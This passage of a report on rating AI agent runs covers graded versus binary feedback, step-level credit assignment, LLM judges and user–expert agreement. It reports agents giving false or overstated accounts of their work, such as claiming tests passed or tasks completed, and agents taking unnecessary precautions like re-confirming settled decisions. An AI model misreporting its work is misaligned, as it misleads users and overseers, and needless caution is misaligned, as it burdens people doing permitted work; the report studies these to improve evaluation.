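With w = 0.5, both runs get a reward of 3.5. With w = 0.8, run C gets the higher reward, 4.4 to 2.6. With w = 0.4, run D does, 3.8 to 3.2, so training would favour a failed run with a good explanation. A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. If nothing should make up for a missing refund, the developer can give every run without a claim the lowest reward and use the weighted sum only for the rest.

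For one of their training methods, Wang, Dong and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.65, correctness at 0.8 and coherence at 0.45 because these weights best separated good from bad responses in RewardBench. An attribute's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the annotators' scores gives 0.83, 1.02 and 0.29, so coherence has less than a third of the influence of correctness, although its weight is more than half as large.

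Separate scores may add little if raters barely distinguish between the attributes. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got a slightly better RewardBench score from helpfulness alone (93.0) than from all five attributes (92.4). The other attributes can still help a developer see why a score is low. Wang, Dong and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity separately helps prevent a reward model from scoring responses higher just because they are longer.

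### Rating-based reinforcement learning

The methods so far score an output as a whole. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) used ratings of short video clips to train a model that predicts a reward for every step of a simulated robot's behaviour. They add up the predicted rewards for each clip, discounting later steps, and rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

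They then place the boundaries between levels so that each level contains as many clips as the rater put there. Suppose the rescaled totals for runs E, D, C, B and A are 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The specialist gave one run one star and one run two stars, so the boundaries above these levels are 0.15 and 0.5, each halfway between neighbouring totals. No run got three stars, so that level has no width, and the boundary between four and five stars is 0.8. The model gives a level the highest probability when the total is in the middle of that level, and training maximises the probability of the actual ratings.

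One of the researchers rated a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight, but the test had one informed rater and three training runs per scale. In tests with artificial ratings, more levels helped a walking robot and hurt a four-legged one, so the results don't show a single best number of levels.

White and colleagues also had 20 people with no experience of these robots train the robots using both ratings and comparisons. Ratings worked as well as comparisons or better, and participants found them less demanding. But the rating scale had only two levels, so the study suggests that absolute ratings are preferable to comparisons, but doesn't show whether graded ratings are better than binary ones. Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. Since each comparison covers two clips, they judged more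 clips per minute when comparing.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that this loss pulls all clips in a level towards the middle of that level, even if some are better than others. The rater's true reward function may therefore not minimise the loss. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted total and compares the ranks with the ratings. For runs A, C, D and E, the correct ranks are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the model wrongly puts D above C, the squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is their mean, 0.5. R4 needs no boundaries between levels and makes no assumption about the size of the steps between them, but it also ignores how far apart two runs are.

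Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks and could choose how many rating levels to use. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some had a level that they gave to only one clip. Robots trained with R4 learned significantly faster and reached higher scores than those trained with White and colleagues' method.

Other papers have extended the approach. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the ratings when training the policy, moving it further away from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human raters with AI models that can interpret images.

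### Few studies train LLM agents this way

Very few published studies train LLM agents on graded ratings from people. Recent studies of agents use grades from LLMs, or grades that people gave for purposes other than training.

In *ClawTrack* (2026), three professionals graded 50 turns from agent runs on four dimensions. The researchers used these grades to check an LLM judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the average human score. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an LLM instead of people to score each action of a web agent from −3 to +3. Its scale combines the action's usefulness with the evaluator's certainty. A score of +3 means that the action was clearly useful and the evaluator is certain, while +1 means that it might be useful and the evaluator is very unsure. An action that saved the task could therefore get +1 if its effect was hard to see.

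A developer who trains an LLM agent on star ratings today therefore has to rely on evidence from chatbots and simulated robots. The robot studies are closer to LLM agents in that they involve sequences of actions, but their clips are short. White and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, which a rater can take in at a glance, unlike a 12-step rebooking.

### The case for and against grades

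Supporters of grades argue that the size of a difference matters. The gain from 91.5 to 92.7 when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scaled their comparisons supports this, though it is small. But *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, analyses HelpSteer3 and finds that binary preferences already contain most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and that scores add only a little. This test favours comparisons because the quantity to recover is itself a preference, and it can't measure the value of knowing that both responses were bad.

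Grades also provide an absolute standard. Adding the same number to a Bradley–Terry model's rewards for all responses to one request leaves every comparison unchanged, so its scores can't be compared across requests. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, while their regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". If the agent attempts each task several times and training subtracts the average reward for that task, the added number cancels out and the lack of an absolute standard matters little. An absolute standard is much more important when the agent runs each task only once, or when the developer wants to keep only runs above a fixed score.

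Critics object that the steps between grades are unequal. Ordinal regression only partly solves this problem, because its cut-offs show how raters use the scale but not how much the outcomes matter. The specialist may rate runs D and E close together, although a missed trip is far worse for the traveller than a missing refund. If the agent has to weigh such risks against each other, the developer should set the rewards for the outcomes herself.

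Another objection is that raters apply different standards and change them over time. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by shifting labels in their training data by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed close to the original 0.843 because the cut-offs adjusted. Assigning labels at random, as a careless rater might, was much more harmful. The results held up with a quarter of the labels replaced this way but got worse beyond that.

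However, real raters don't all shift together. The eight people in the study by Kharyal and colleagues used the scale very differently, but each reward model learned from only one of them, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer pools their ratings. Standardising each rater's scores helps with pooling, as does an ordinal model with separate cut-offs for each rater who has rated enough runs. To detect drift, the developer can mix in runs that the specialist rated months ago. If run C now gets three stars, the specialist's standards may have risen, and the developer can fit new cut-offs for the recent ratings instead of training the agent as if its work had got worse.

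## Scoring a run of many steps

When the travel specialist gives a run two stars, she condenses 12 steps into one number. A rater can read all of a single answer, but a run is spread over many pages and actions, and most raters see only the end of it. A run also changes things outside the conversation, such as a booking or a bank balance, and the agent's text may not mention these changes. The developer therefore has to decide which parts of a run a score should cover.

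### What one verdict leaves open

Suppose each of the 12 steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 12 are then right in 0.95¹² = 54% of runs, so the agent fails almost half of its runs although nearly every step is right. With 50 steps, only 8% of runs would be fully correct. Raising the accuracy of each step by just two percentage points, to 97%, would raise the share of fully correct 12-step runs to 69%. For that share to reach 90%, the agent would have to get each step right 99.1% of the time.

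Real agents succeed on more runs than the formula predicts, for two reasons. They can notice and repair a mistake, and one mistake often causes the next, so mistakes cluster in fewer runs.

A developer who sees a thumbs-down knows that something went wrong, but not where. If exactly one of the 12 steps is wrong and all are equally suspect, she still lacks log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information, so finding the faulty step can take four more yes-or-no questions. She could ask the specialist whether everything was still in order after step 6, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Under the assumptions above, 74% of failed runs contain exactly one wrong step. The rest contain more, which leaves more to find.

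### Spreading one score over the steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the final score. The simplest method, used in the policy-gradient update described earlier, is to give every step the same weight and rely on many runs to separate good steps from bad ones.

The developer can also discount the score for steps further from the end. If the score is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back, step 12 gets the full blame, step 9 gets 73% of it and step 1 gets 31%. This works if mistakes usually happen late. But in the flight example, steps 10 to 12 get more blame than step 9, where the agent abandoned the form.

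A more precise method measures how much each step changed the chance of success. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human-labelled runs by agents that operate a computer, defines an incorrect step as one that makes success less likely. The table applies this method to the flight run, assuming that each remaining step has a 95% chance of being right and that the agent never returns to the form.

| Step | Chance of a fully correct run before | After | Credit in percentage points |
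|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 54% | 57% | +3 |
| 8 (right) | 77% | 81% | +4 |
| 9 (wrong) | 81% | 0% | −81 |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Step 9 now takes all the blame, and the eight steps before it earn a little credit.

The developer can estimate these chances with a Monte Carlo method. She restarts the agent many times from each step, lets it finish and counts the successes. With 20 continuations per step, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to find a drop of 81 points but not a gain of 3. The 12 steps require 240 extra runs. The agent can't buy the same airline seat 240 times, and no specialist wants to score that many continuations, so this method needs a test environment and an automatic check of the result.

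Automatic step labels agree with human judgement better for some kinds of step than for others. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers checked 450 labels for the reasoning steps of a model that writes software tests and corrected 46. They started from the existing labels, which may make agreement look higher than if they had labelled the steps from scratch.

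*PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. The researchers' own labels for 50 runs agreed with the model's 84% of the time. Agreement between the model and a more advanced one, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Judging whether an answer is right is apparently much easier than judging whether a reasoning step was useful.

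### Four ways to score the flight run

Instead of inferring the faulty step from a final score, the developer can ask the specialist for more detail. The table compares four options.

| What the specialist scores | Her answer for the flight run | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, with one verdict | Fail | 1 bit |
| The whole run, with one grade | 2 stars | 2.3 bits |
| Every step, as right or wrong | Step 9 wrong, the other 11 right | 12 bits |
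| Five pass/fail questions | Arrived the same evening: pass. Refund claim submitted: fail. No unrequested changes: pass. No wasted steps: pass. Summary true: fail. | 5 bits |

The outcome verdict is enough for a developer who only needs a success rate, but neither it nor the grade mentions the refund.

Step labels identify the fault most precisely, but the specialist has to inspect all 12 steps. Some faults are also hard to assign to one step. She could blame step 9, where the agent left the form, or the last step, where it stopped without going back. If the developer averages the labels, the run scores 92%, which looks like a success.

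Answering the five questions takes less work than assigning 12 labels, and the developer can act on each answer directly. The answers show that the agent missed the refund and gave a false report, which are separate problems. However, a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of. A sensible routine is to use the questions for every run and ask for the faulty step only when a run fails.

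### Step labels, from mathematics to agents

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It covers written solutions to mathematics problems, not agent runs. People labelled each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, as when it made a valid but poor suggestion. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong. The training set has 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions.

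Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake. Such labels add nothing to an overall verdict unless the solution is incorrect, in which case they add the location of the first mistake. A 12-step solution has 13 possible results (no mistake, or a first mistake at one of the 12 steps), so the labels carry at most 3.7 bits. They take little more work than a verdict, because without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake before she can reject a solution. Similarly, once the travel specialist has failed the flight run, she already knows about the mistake at step 9 and only has to write it down.

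The researchers trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether the final answer was correct. Each model then picked the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam problems. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the problems, compared with 63.8% for the other model. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods, with the large step-trained model supplying the labels instead of humans. Lightman and colleagues note that an earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found similar performance for both kinds of feedback.

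Their reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step has a 0.95 probability of being correct, a 12-step solution scores 0.54 and a 24-step solution scores 0.29. Applying this formula to agents would penalise long runs, even if the extra steps were useful checks, such as looking up the refund status.

Unlike a mathematical proof, an agent's run can also recover from a wrong step. An agent that opens the wrong page and goes back loses only a little time. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* therefore labelled bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the "first consequential error", the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing the task. *VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic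 data and covers reasoning in several subjects, has a middle label for steps that are correct but add little. This label would suit an agent's wasted steps better than PRM800K's "neutral".

### Expert answers and automatic judges

Experts have also answered a short checklist about agents. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by web agents, which operate a browser to do things such as buying a product or updating a work schedule. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning of these runs and answered three yes-or-no questions:

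- Did the agent achieve the goal?
- Did it take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it repeat a sequence of actions without making progress?

These were experts in web agents, not necessarily in the subjects of the tasks. A second expert scored one agent's runs on one group of tasks and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of them. That agent succeeded in about 42% of the runs, so kappa would be roughly 0.78 if both experts passed runs at that rate. Yes-or-no verdicts on long runs can evidently be reliable when the question is clear and the raters have access to the evidence.

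Lù and colleagues then compared the experts' answers with those of 12 LLM judges. They also tested the benchmarks' own rules, which check for a particular answer or final state. The table shows the success rates of the three agents that attempted all the tasks.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
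| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |

The judge was too lenient and the rules were too strict. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name. The errors also changed the ranking. Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under the rules but 9 points lower in the experts' ratings.

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge approved were failures according to the experts. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on approved runs would also train it on those failures. The judge with the lowest precision, 52.5%, graded runs from 1 to 5 and passed those that scored at least 4. But it also used a different model and read summaries of the pages, so the scale may not explain the low precision.

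The judges were good at finding loops. The GPT-4o judge caught 97% of them, and 80% of the loops it reported were real. It also caught 92% of the side effects, but about 12 of every 13 runs it flagged for side effects had none. No judge had a precision above 14% for side effects. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A developer should still check a judge separately on each question, since its accuracy on loops is a poor guide to its accuracy on side effects.

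### What single scores hide

LLM judges can be misled by a good summary, just as the traveller is. Lù and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to buy cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and reported that it had found the right product, and the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that 16 of 32 reviews of coding-agent runs mentioned inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claims by the agent about its work, such as saying that tests had passed when the output showed failures. Raters should therefore see the evidence before the summary, or at least alongside it.

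Side effects are hard to see because they lie outside what the user asked for. If the rebooking agent had also cancelled the traveller's return flight, she might learn about it only at the airport. The *CUARewardBench* annotators had to consider harmful side effects when deciding whether a run succeeded, while Lù and colleagues recorded possible side effects separately. A separate question is more informative because it lets the developer count how often an otherwise successful agent causes harm. The question is easier to answer if raters see a list of everything the run changed, including payments, bookings and sent messages.

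Users may also dislike how an agent worked even when the result is correct. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 20 experienced developers rate 800 coding-agent runs that had all completed their tasks. Half of the runs contained unnecessary precautions, such as asking the user to confirm a decision she had already made. Two developers rated each run from 1 to 5, said whether they would accept the output as it was, and marked any unnecessary actions.

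| Unnecessary precautions | Average grade | Accepted as is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 78% |
| Minor | 3.05 | 52% |
| Clear | 2.20 | 27% |

All 800 runs would have passed if judged only by outcome. Both the grades and the yes-or-no answers showed the difference, so the choice of scale mattered less here than whether raters judged more than the test result. The grades were also fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. But asking raters to mark unnecessary actions may have drawn their attention to this fault and lowered the grades.

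An all-or-nothing score also hides partial success. Gan and colleagues measured progress by dividing each task into subgoals that a reviewer can verify:

P(t) = subgoals verified after step t / all subgoals

If the flight task has four subgoals (find a flight, buy the seat, send the itinerary, claim the refund), the run ends at P = 75%, although its outcome score is 0. P can also fall if the agent undoes something it got right. P usually weights all subgoals equally, so a missing itinerary would count as much as a missing seat.

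Gan and colleagues applied this to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which attempted 165 web tasks. In 40 failed runs that used all 25 allowed actions, the agent's best verified progress averaged 56%, and in eight of them it reached at least 80%. In one failed task, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report. The agent's own notes were not a reliable guide to progress, since it recorded full completion in 7 of the 102 failed runs.

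Across four versions of the agent's set-up, reviewers found 47 successful runs that the automatic check had rejected. Correcting these errors raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But they reviewed only the failed runs, so they could not find any that the check had wrongly passed. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which 10.7% of passing runs had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing checks. A developer should therefore have people review a random sample of passes as well as failures.

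### Turning comments into a checklist

A developer who doesn't know which questions to ask can start from people's open-ended comments on the runs. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) turns such comments into metrics for agents in four steps.

1. A language model splits each comment into separate points, links each point to the behaviour it refers to, and marks it as positive or negative. "The new flight is perfect, but you forgot the refund" contains one of each.
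2. A language model groups similar behaviours into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
3. An LLM judge gives every run +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each metric.
4. A language model matches these scores with the original comments. Coverage is the share of points in the comments that match a score, and redundancy is the share of +1 and −1 scores that match no comment. The researchers keep the metrics with the lowest redundancy among those with nearly the highest coverage.

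The comments came from end users and from five of the researchers, who acted as expert observers. The end users had commented on 197 runs in which they worked with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers commented on runs by the other agents, which browsed the web, played text games or took part in simulated social situations. They went through each run step by step and wrote one comment, which took less than five minutes.

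The best sets of metrics covered between 60% and 88% of the points in the comments, depending on the type of agent. Coverage was less than 5 percentage points lower for comments the researchers had held back. People checked samples of results from the first, third and fourth steps and found 90% to 95% fully correct.

Zhu and colleagues also used the metrics to improve agents. Two of them rewrote a game-playing agent's instructions to raise its scores, and its success rate rose from 33% to 53% over three rounds. The team also fine-tuned a web agent on the 10% of its runs that scored best, which raised its success rate from 34.8% to 39.7%. Fine-tuning on runs chosen by an LLM's verdict on whether the agent had reached its goal brought no significant improvement. This is evidence that several specific scores can be more useful for training agents than one verdict, although an LLM produced the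 scores and people supplied only the comments.

The method can find only the faults that someone mentions. If every traveller believes the agent's summary, no comment will lead to a metric for missing refunds. In the runs with end users, the judge gave a negative score for "responsiveness and efficiency" 75% of the time, but for "data analysis competence" only 2% of the time. The agent may have been good at data analysis, or users may have been unable to spot its mistakes. Comparing the study's users with its experts can't settle this, because the two groups commented on different agents.

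### Session ratings in coding agents

Companies also collect ratings of whole sessions, in which a user may give an agent several tasks in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to the product's *Data usage* documentation, the answer records only the rating and no part of the conversation. Users may then see a request to let Anthropic look at the transcript, which the software uploads only if they select "Yes". Anthropic describes the rating as a "simple product satisfaction metric" and says it does not use the survey's answers or transcripts to train its models.

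This protects users' privacy, but a low rating alone doesn't identify the task or the step that went wrong. Ratings can show whether satisfaction rises or falls after an update. To find out why, Anthropic depends on users who agree to share a transcript, and their sessions may not be typical. For example, users at organisations that don't allow the company to retain data never see the second question.

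Researchers also estimate session scores without asking the user. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, used a language model to score each session from 0 to 100. The model's instructions count it as a good sign when the user confirms satisfaction or moves on to a new topic, but a programmer who wrongly believes that all tests passed will do the same. The scoring instructions in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tell the model to trust code changes and test output more than unsupported claims in the conversation. They are better for measuring whether the work was correct than those of *SWE-chat*, which give more weight to whether the user seemed satisfied.

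A single score for a session combines whether the agent completed the task with how much help it needed. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a service called Agent Arena, which compares agents in live sessions by assigning their components at random. It separately records whether the user confirms that the task is done, how much they praise or complain, and how much effort they put into steering the agent. Developers can then distinguish a session that went smoothly from one that succeeded only because the user repeatedly corrected the agent.

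Another signal is whether users keep the agent's work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that in the 6,000 sessions analysed by the *SWE-chat* researchers, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved versions of the projects. The rest was not necessarily bad, since programmers also delete good code when their plans change. But this measure requires no rating from the user, and it reflects what she learned after reading the agent's summary.

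## Measuring how far users and experts differ

A developer who relies on users' scores needs to know how a domain expert would have scored the same work. The eBay study found almost no relation between users' scores and experts' scores. Xi and colleagues based their warning about graded ratings on this study, but its details support a narrower conclusion than theirs.

### The eBay study

eBay used a program to translate product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and five stars, with the instruction to "rate this translation". Kreutzer and colleagues collected 148,000 of these ratings for 69,412 titles and averaged them where a title had more than one. At least half of the titles had five stars.

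To check the ratings, the researchers had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again, using a written definition of each level. Four stars required all the information in the original, and five also required fluent Spanish. The annotators' average ratings had almost no correlation with the users' ratings (Spearman correlation of −0.05). But the annotators hardly agreed with each other either (Fleiss' kappa of 0.12).

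Three other annotators marked whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. A majority of the annotators agreed with 42.3% of the ratings, mostly the high ones. Kappa among these annotators was 0.45.

In one case, a seller offered seeds for three kinds of bush bean, including Purple King and Top Crop. The translated title left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the wrong variety, giving "Top Crop King". Users gave the translation one star, the first group of expert annotators gave it an average of 4.66, and the second group rejected the users' rating. Under the annotators' instructions, a title with wrong information should get at most three stars. One star seems harsh, but 4.66 is hard to defend, so the experts' scores are not a reliable standard here.

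Kreutzer and colleagues then used the data to train a translation system that had never seen product titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Shuffled star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Imitating all of eBay's rated translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random subset of the same size | 34.16 |

The real ratings worked no better as rewards than shuffled ones. Training the system to imitate eBay's translations helped a lot, but mainly because it exposed the system to product titles. Selecting five-star titles instead of a random subset made no significant difference, although this was a weak test because 55% of the random subset also had five stars.

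Another method used a reward model trained on the ratings. It raised the predicted user rating, but BLEU stayed at 28.41 because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

Shoppers' searches gave a better signal. The researchers took 164,065 titles that people had clicked on after searching in Spanish, and rewarded the system for using the search words in its translations. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura" for "lock", so it matched only one of the two words. With this reward, titles contained 68.1% of the search words, up from 46.0% before training, and BLEU reached 34.52. Most of that gain again came from exposure to product titles, since imitating the same titles without the reward gave 63.2% of the search words and a BLEU of 34.39. The reward itself added about five percentage points to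 the share of search words used, which was the measure it directly rewarded.

### Does the study count against five stars?

The rise in kappa from 0.12 to 0.45 is weak evidence that people agree more when they give yes-or-no answers, because the two tasks differed in other ways. The second task used different annotators and different items. It also asked a different question, whether a user's rating was reasonable, and annotators could see that rating while they decided. Fleiss' kappa widens the gap further because it gives no credit for near-agreement on the five-star task.

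The users also had no definitions of the levels, while the experts had a paragraph defining each one. In the later study with TED talks, students' five-point ratings improved translations, so a five-point scale does not in itself prevent learning.

The 42.3% is hard to generalise too, because the researchers used a "balanced" sample, presumably with similar numbers of high and low ratings. Suppose annotators accept 80% of ratings with four or five stars and 17% of the rest. They would then accept 42% of a sample with equal numbers at each star level, but 61% of a sample in which seven in ten ratings had four or five stars, as real users' ratings might.

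None of this explains why users' and experts' average ratings were uncorrelated. Noise in the experts' ratings might be enough to explain it, depending on how far noise can lower a correlation.

### A procedure for measuring the gap

For an agent, a developer can measure the gap in five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of runs. If she deliberately includes more bad runs, she has to weight the results to match the real mix.
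2. Ask both groups the same question on the same scale, and get at least two independent scores from each group for some of the runs.
3. Subtract the experts' average from the users' average. This is the shift in level.
4. Correlate the two groups' scores across runs to see whether they rank the runs alike.
5. Correct the correlation for noise.

The six invented runs from the first section show why level and ranking need separate figures. The traveller gave 1.17 stars more than the specialist on average, and the mean squared difference between their ratings was 2.17. The difference in their averages accounts for 1.17² = 1.36 of this, or 63%. The remaining 0.81 is disagreement about particular runs, and about 70% of it comes from run 1, the one with the missing refund.

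If users' ratings differ from experts' by a constant amount, the difference matters only for decisions with a fixed threshold, such as requiring an average of four stars before release. Differences in ranking can also mislead a developer who compares two versions of an agent.

The noise correction in step 5 assumes that each score is the sum of a group's stable opinion of the run and an independent random error. The errors add to the variance of the scores but not to the covariance between the groups, which makes the correlation smaller:

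observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of users × reliability of experts)

Here, reliability is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from its stable opinion. The true correlation between user and expert opinions can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation between their scores can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, that limit is √0.12 = 0.35. If a developer observes a correlation of 0.28, dividing it by 0.35 gives a true correlation of about 0.8. Most of the apparent disagreement is therefore noise rather than a difference in what users and experts want.

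The same calculation gives a different result for eBay. If the kappa of 0.12 roughly measures one annotator's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.29 for the average of three. Kreutzer and colleagues don't report the users' reliability. If it was 0.18 for the average of the roughly two ratings each title had, the ceiling is √(0.29 × 0.18) = 0.23.

With 1,000 titles, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the result of −0.05 is clearly below 0.23. Noise alone could explain this result only if the users' ratings were almost entirely random. They probably weren't, because the reward model's predictions, based only on the text, correlated at 0.10 with ratings it had not trained on. Users therefore probably judged something different from what the experts judged, which would also be a problem on a binary scale.

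The correction treats a mistake that a whole group shares, such as the travellers' belief in a false summary, as a stable opinion. If the specialists also read only the summary, both groups make the same mistake and the correlation is too high.

### What more raters buy

Averaging ratings from several people in each group makes each group's score more reliable, which raises the ceiling. The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula, starting from the same reliabilities of 0.3 for one user and 0.4 for one expert.

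| Raters per run | Users' reliability | Experts' reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 1 expert | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 user, 3 experts | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 users, 3 experts | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 10 users, 1 expert | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 10 users, 10 experts | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

This is harder with agents because only one traveller experienced the flight run. The ceiling stays below √0.3 = 0.55 however many specialists review the run. Other lay people can rate the run from its record, but they are outside observers who did not need the flight. The developer can instead ask the same traveller to rate it again some days later, when she is less likely to remember her first answer.

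More raters also make the corrected correlation more precise. With 200 runs and one rater from each group, the observed correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14 if it is low. The correction divides by 0.35, which widens the margin to 0.40, too wide to be very useful. Having three raters from each group reduces it to about 0.23. Spreading the same number of ratings over 600 runs, with one rater from each group, gives the same margin.

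Expert panels differ widely in how much averaging they need. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.158, but their average score had a correlation of 0.715 with an LLM judge's. This is unsurprising, because the formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average of 16 such experts. A single expert's scores would have had an expected correlation of only about 0.33 with the judge's, so a developer who had hired just one expert might have discarded a useful judge.

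Three legal experts in *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, agreed much more closely. They rated 50 answers from 0 to 10, with an average correlation of 0.70. The average of all three ratings would therefore have a reliability of 0.88. Even so, the mean absolute error in their ratings was almost two points.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison than eBay's, in which both groups rated translations on the same scale. The study used ten sets of English–German and ten of Chinese–English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Some of the sets were by human translators. Each segment, usually a sentence, was rated from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) by one crowd worker and three professional translators. The table shows four of the English–German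 sets.

| Translations | Crowd | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |
| Average of all ten | 5.06 | 4.01 | 1.04 |

The crowd workers were about one point more lenient than the professionals on average. The difference is small for the best translations and large for the worst, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting one point. The crowd's averages span less than half a point, while the professionals' span 1.84 points.

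Despite this, both groups ranked the ten English–German sets in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.94). They disagreed most about the human paraphrase, which the crowd ranked below two machine systems and the professionals ranked above every machine system.

For Chinese–English, the correlation was only about 0.3. Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh. Many of the machine systems were almost tied, so their exact order means little, but the crowd missed the clearest difference the professionals saw, which was between the human and machine translations.

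*WMT*'s own ratings for Chinese–English correlated negatively with professional judgements. The crowd workers who gave those ratings compared each output with a human translation rather than with the Chinese original. Comparing their ratings with the professionals' therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of a different task, which the second step of the procedure is meant to prevent.

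*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier project in 11 languages in which crowd workers also gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did. So crowd workers' leniency is not limited to the 2020 competition.

Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals mark every error. Major errors usually counted for five points and minor errors for one. These scores ranked the systems almost exactly as the professionals' ratings had, but the two methods agreed much less on single segments, with a Kendall correlation (another rank correlation) of about 0.5. Even professionals differed in severity, and the strictest Chinese–English annotator recorded 79% more error points than the most lenient. A user–expert correlation is therefore hard to judge without an expert–expert correlation to compare it with.

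*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement for this kind of error marking of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking the systems almost as the full data did (a Kendall correlation of 0.9) takes 951 segment ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, the harder pair. With a fixed budget, rating three sentences from each of many documents worked better than rating more sentences from fewer documents. For agents, the equivalent would be to cover many tasks before collecting repeated runs of the same one.

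### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, report enough about both groups to apply the noise correction. They studied single responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and about three lay raters per response marked which behaviours a response contained, and how strongly. The behaviours fell into three groups:

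- soothing, such as describing the person's feelings as understandable
- reframing, such as offering another interpretation of events
- endorsing, such as agreeing with the person's moral judgement of others.

The table shows agreement on each group and the ceiling for the averages of three lay raters and two experts.

| Behaviour | Between lay raters | Between experts | Ceiling | Lay average with expert average |
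|---|---|---|---|---|
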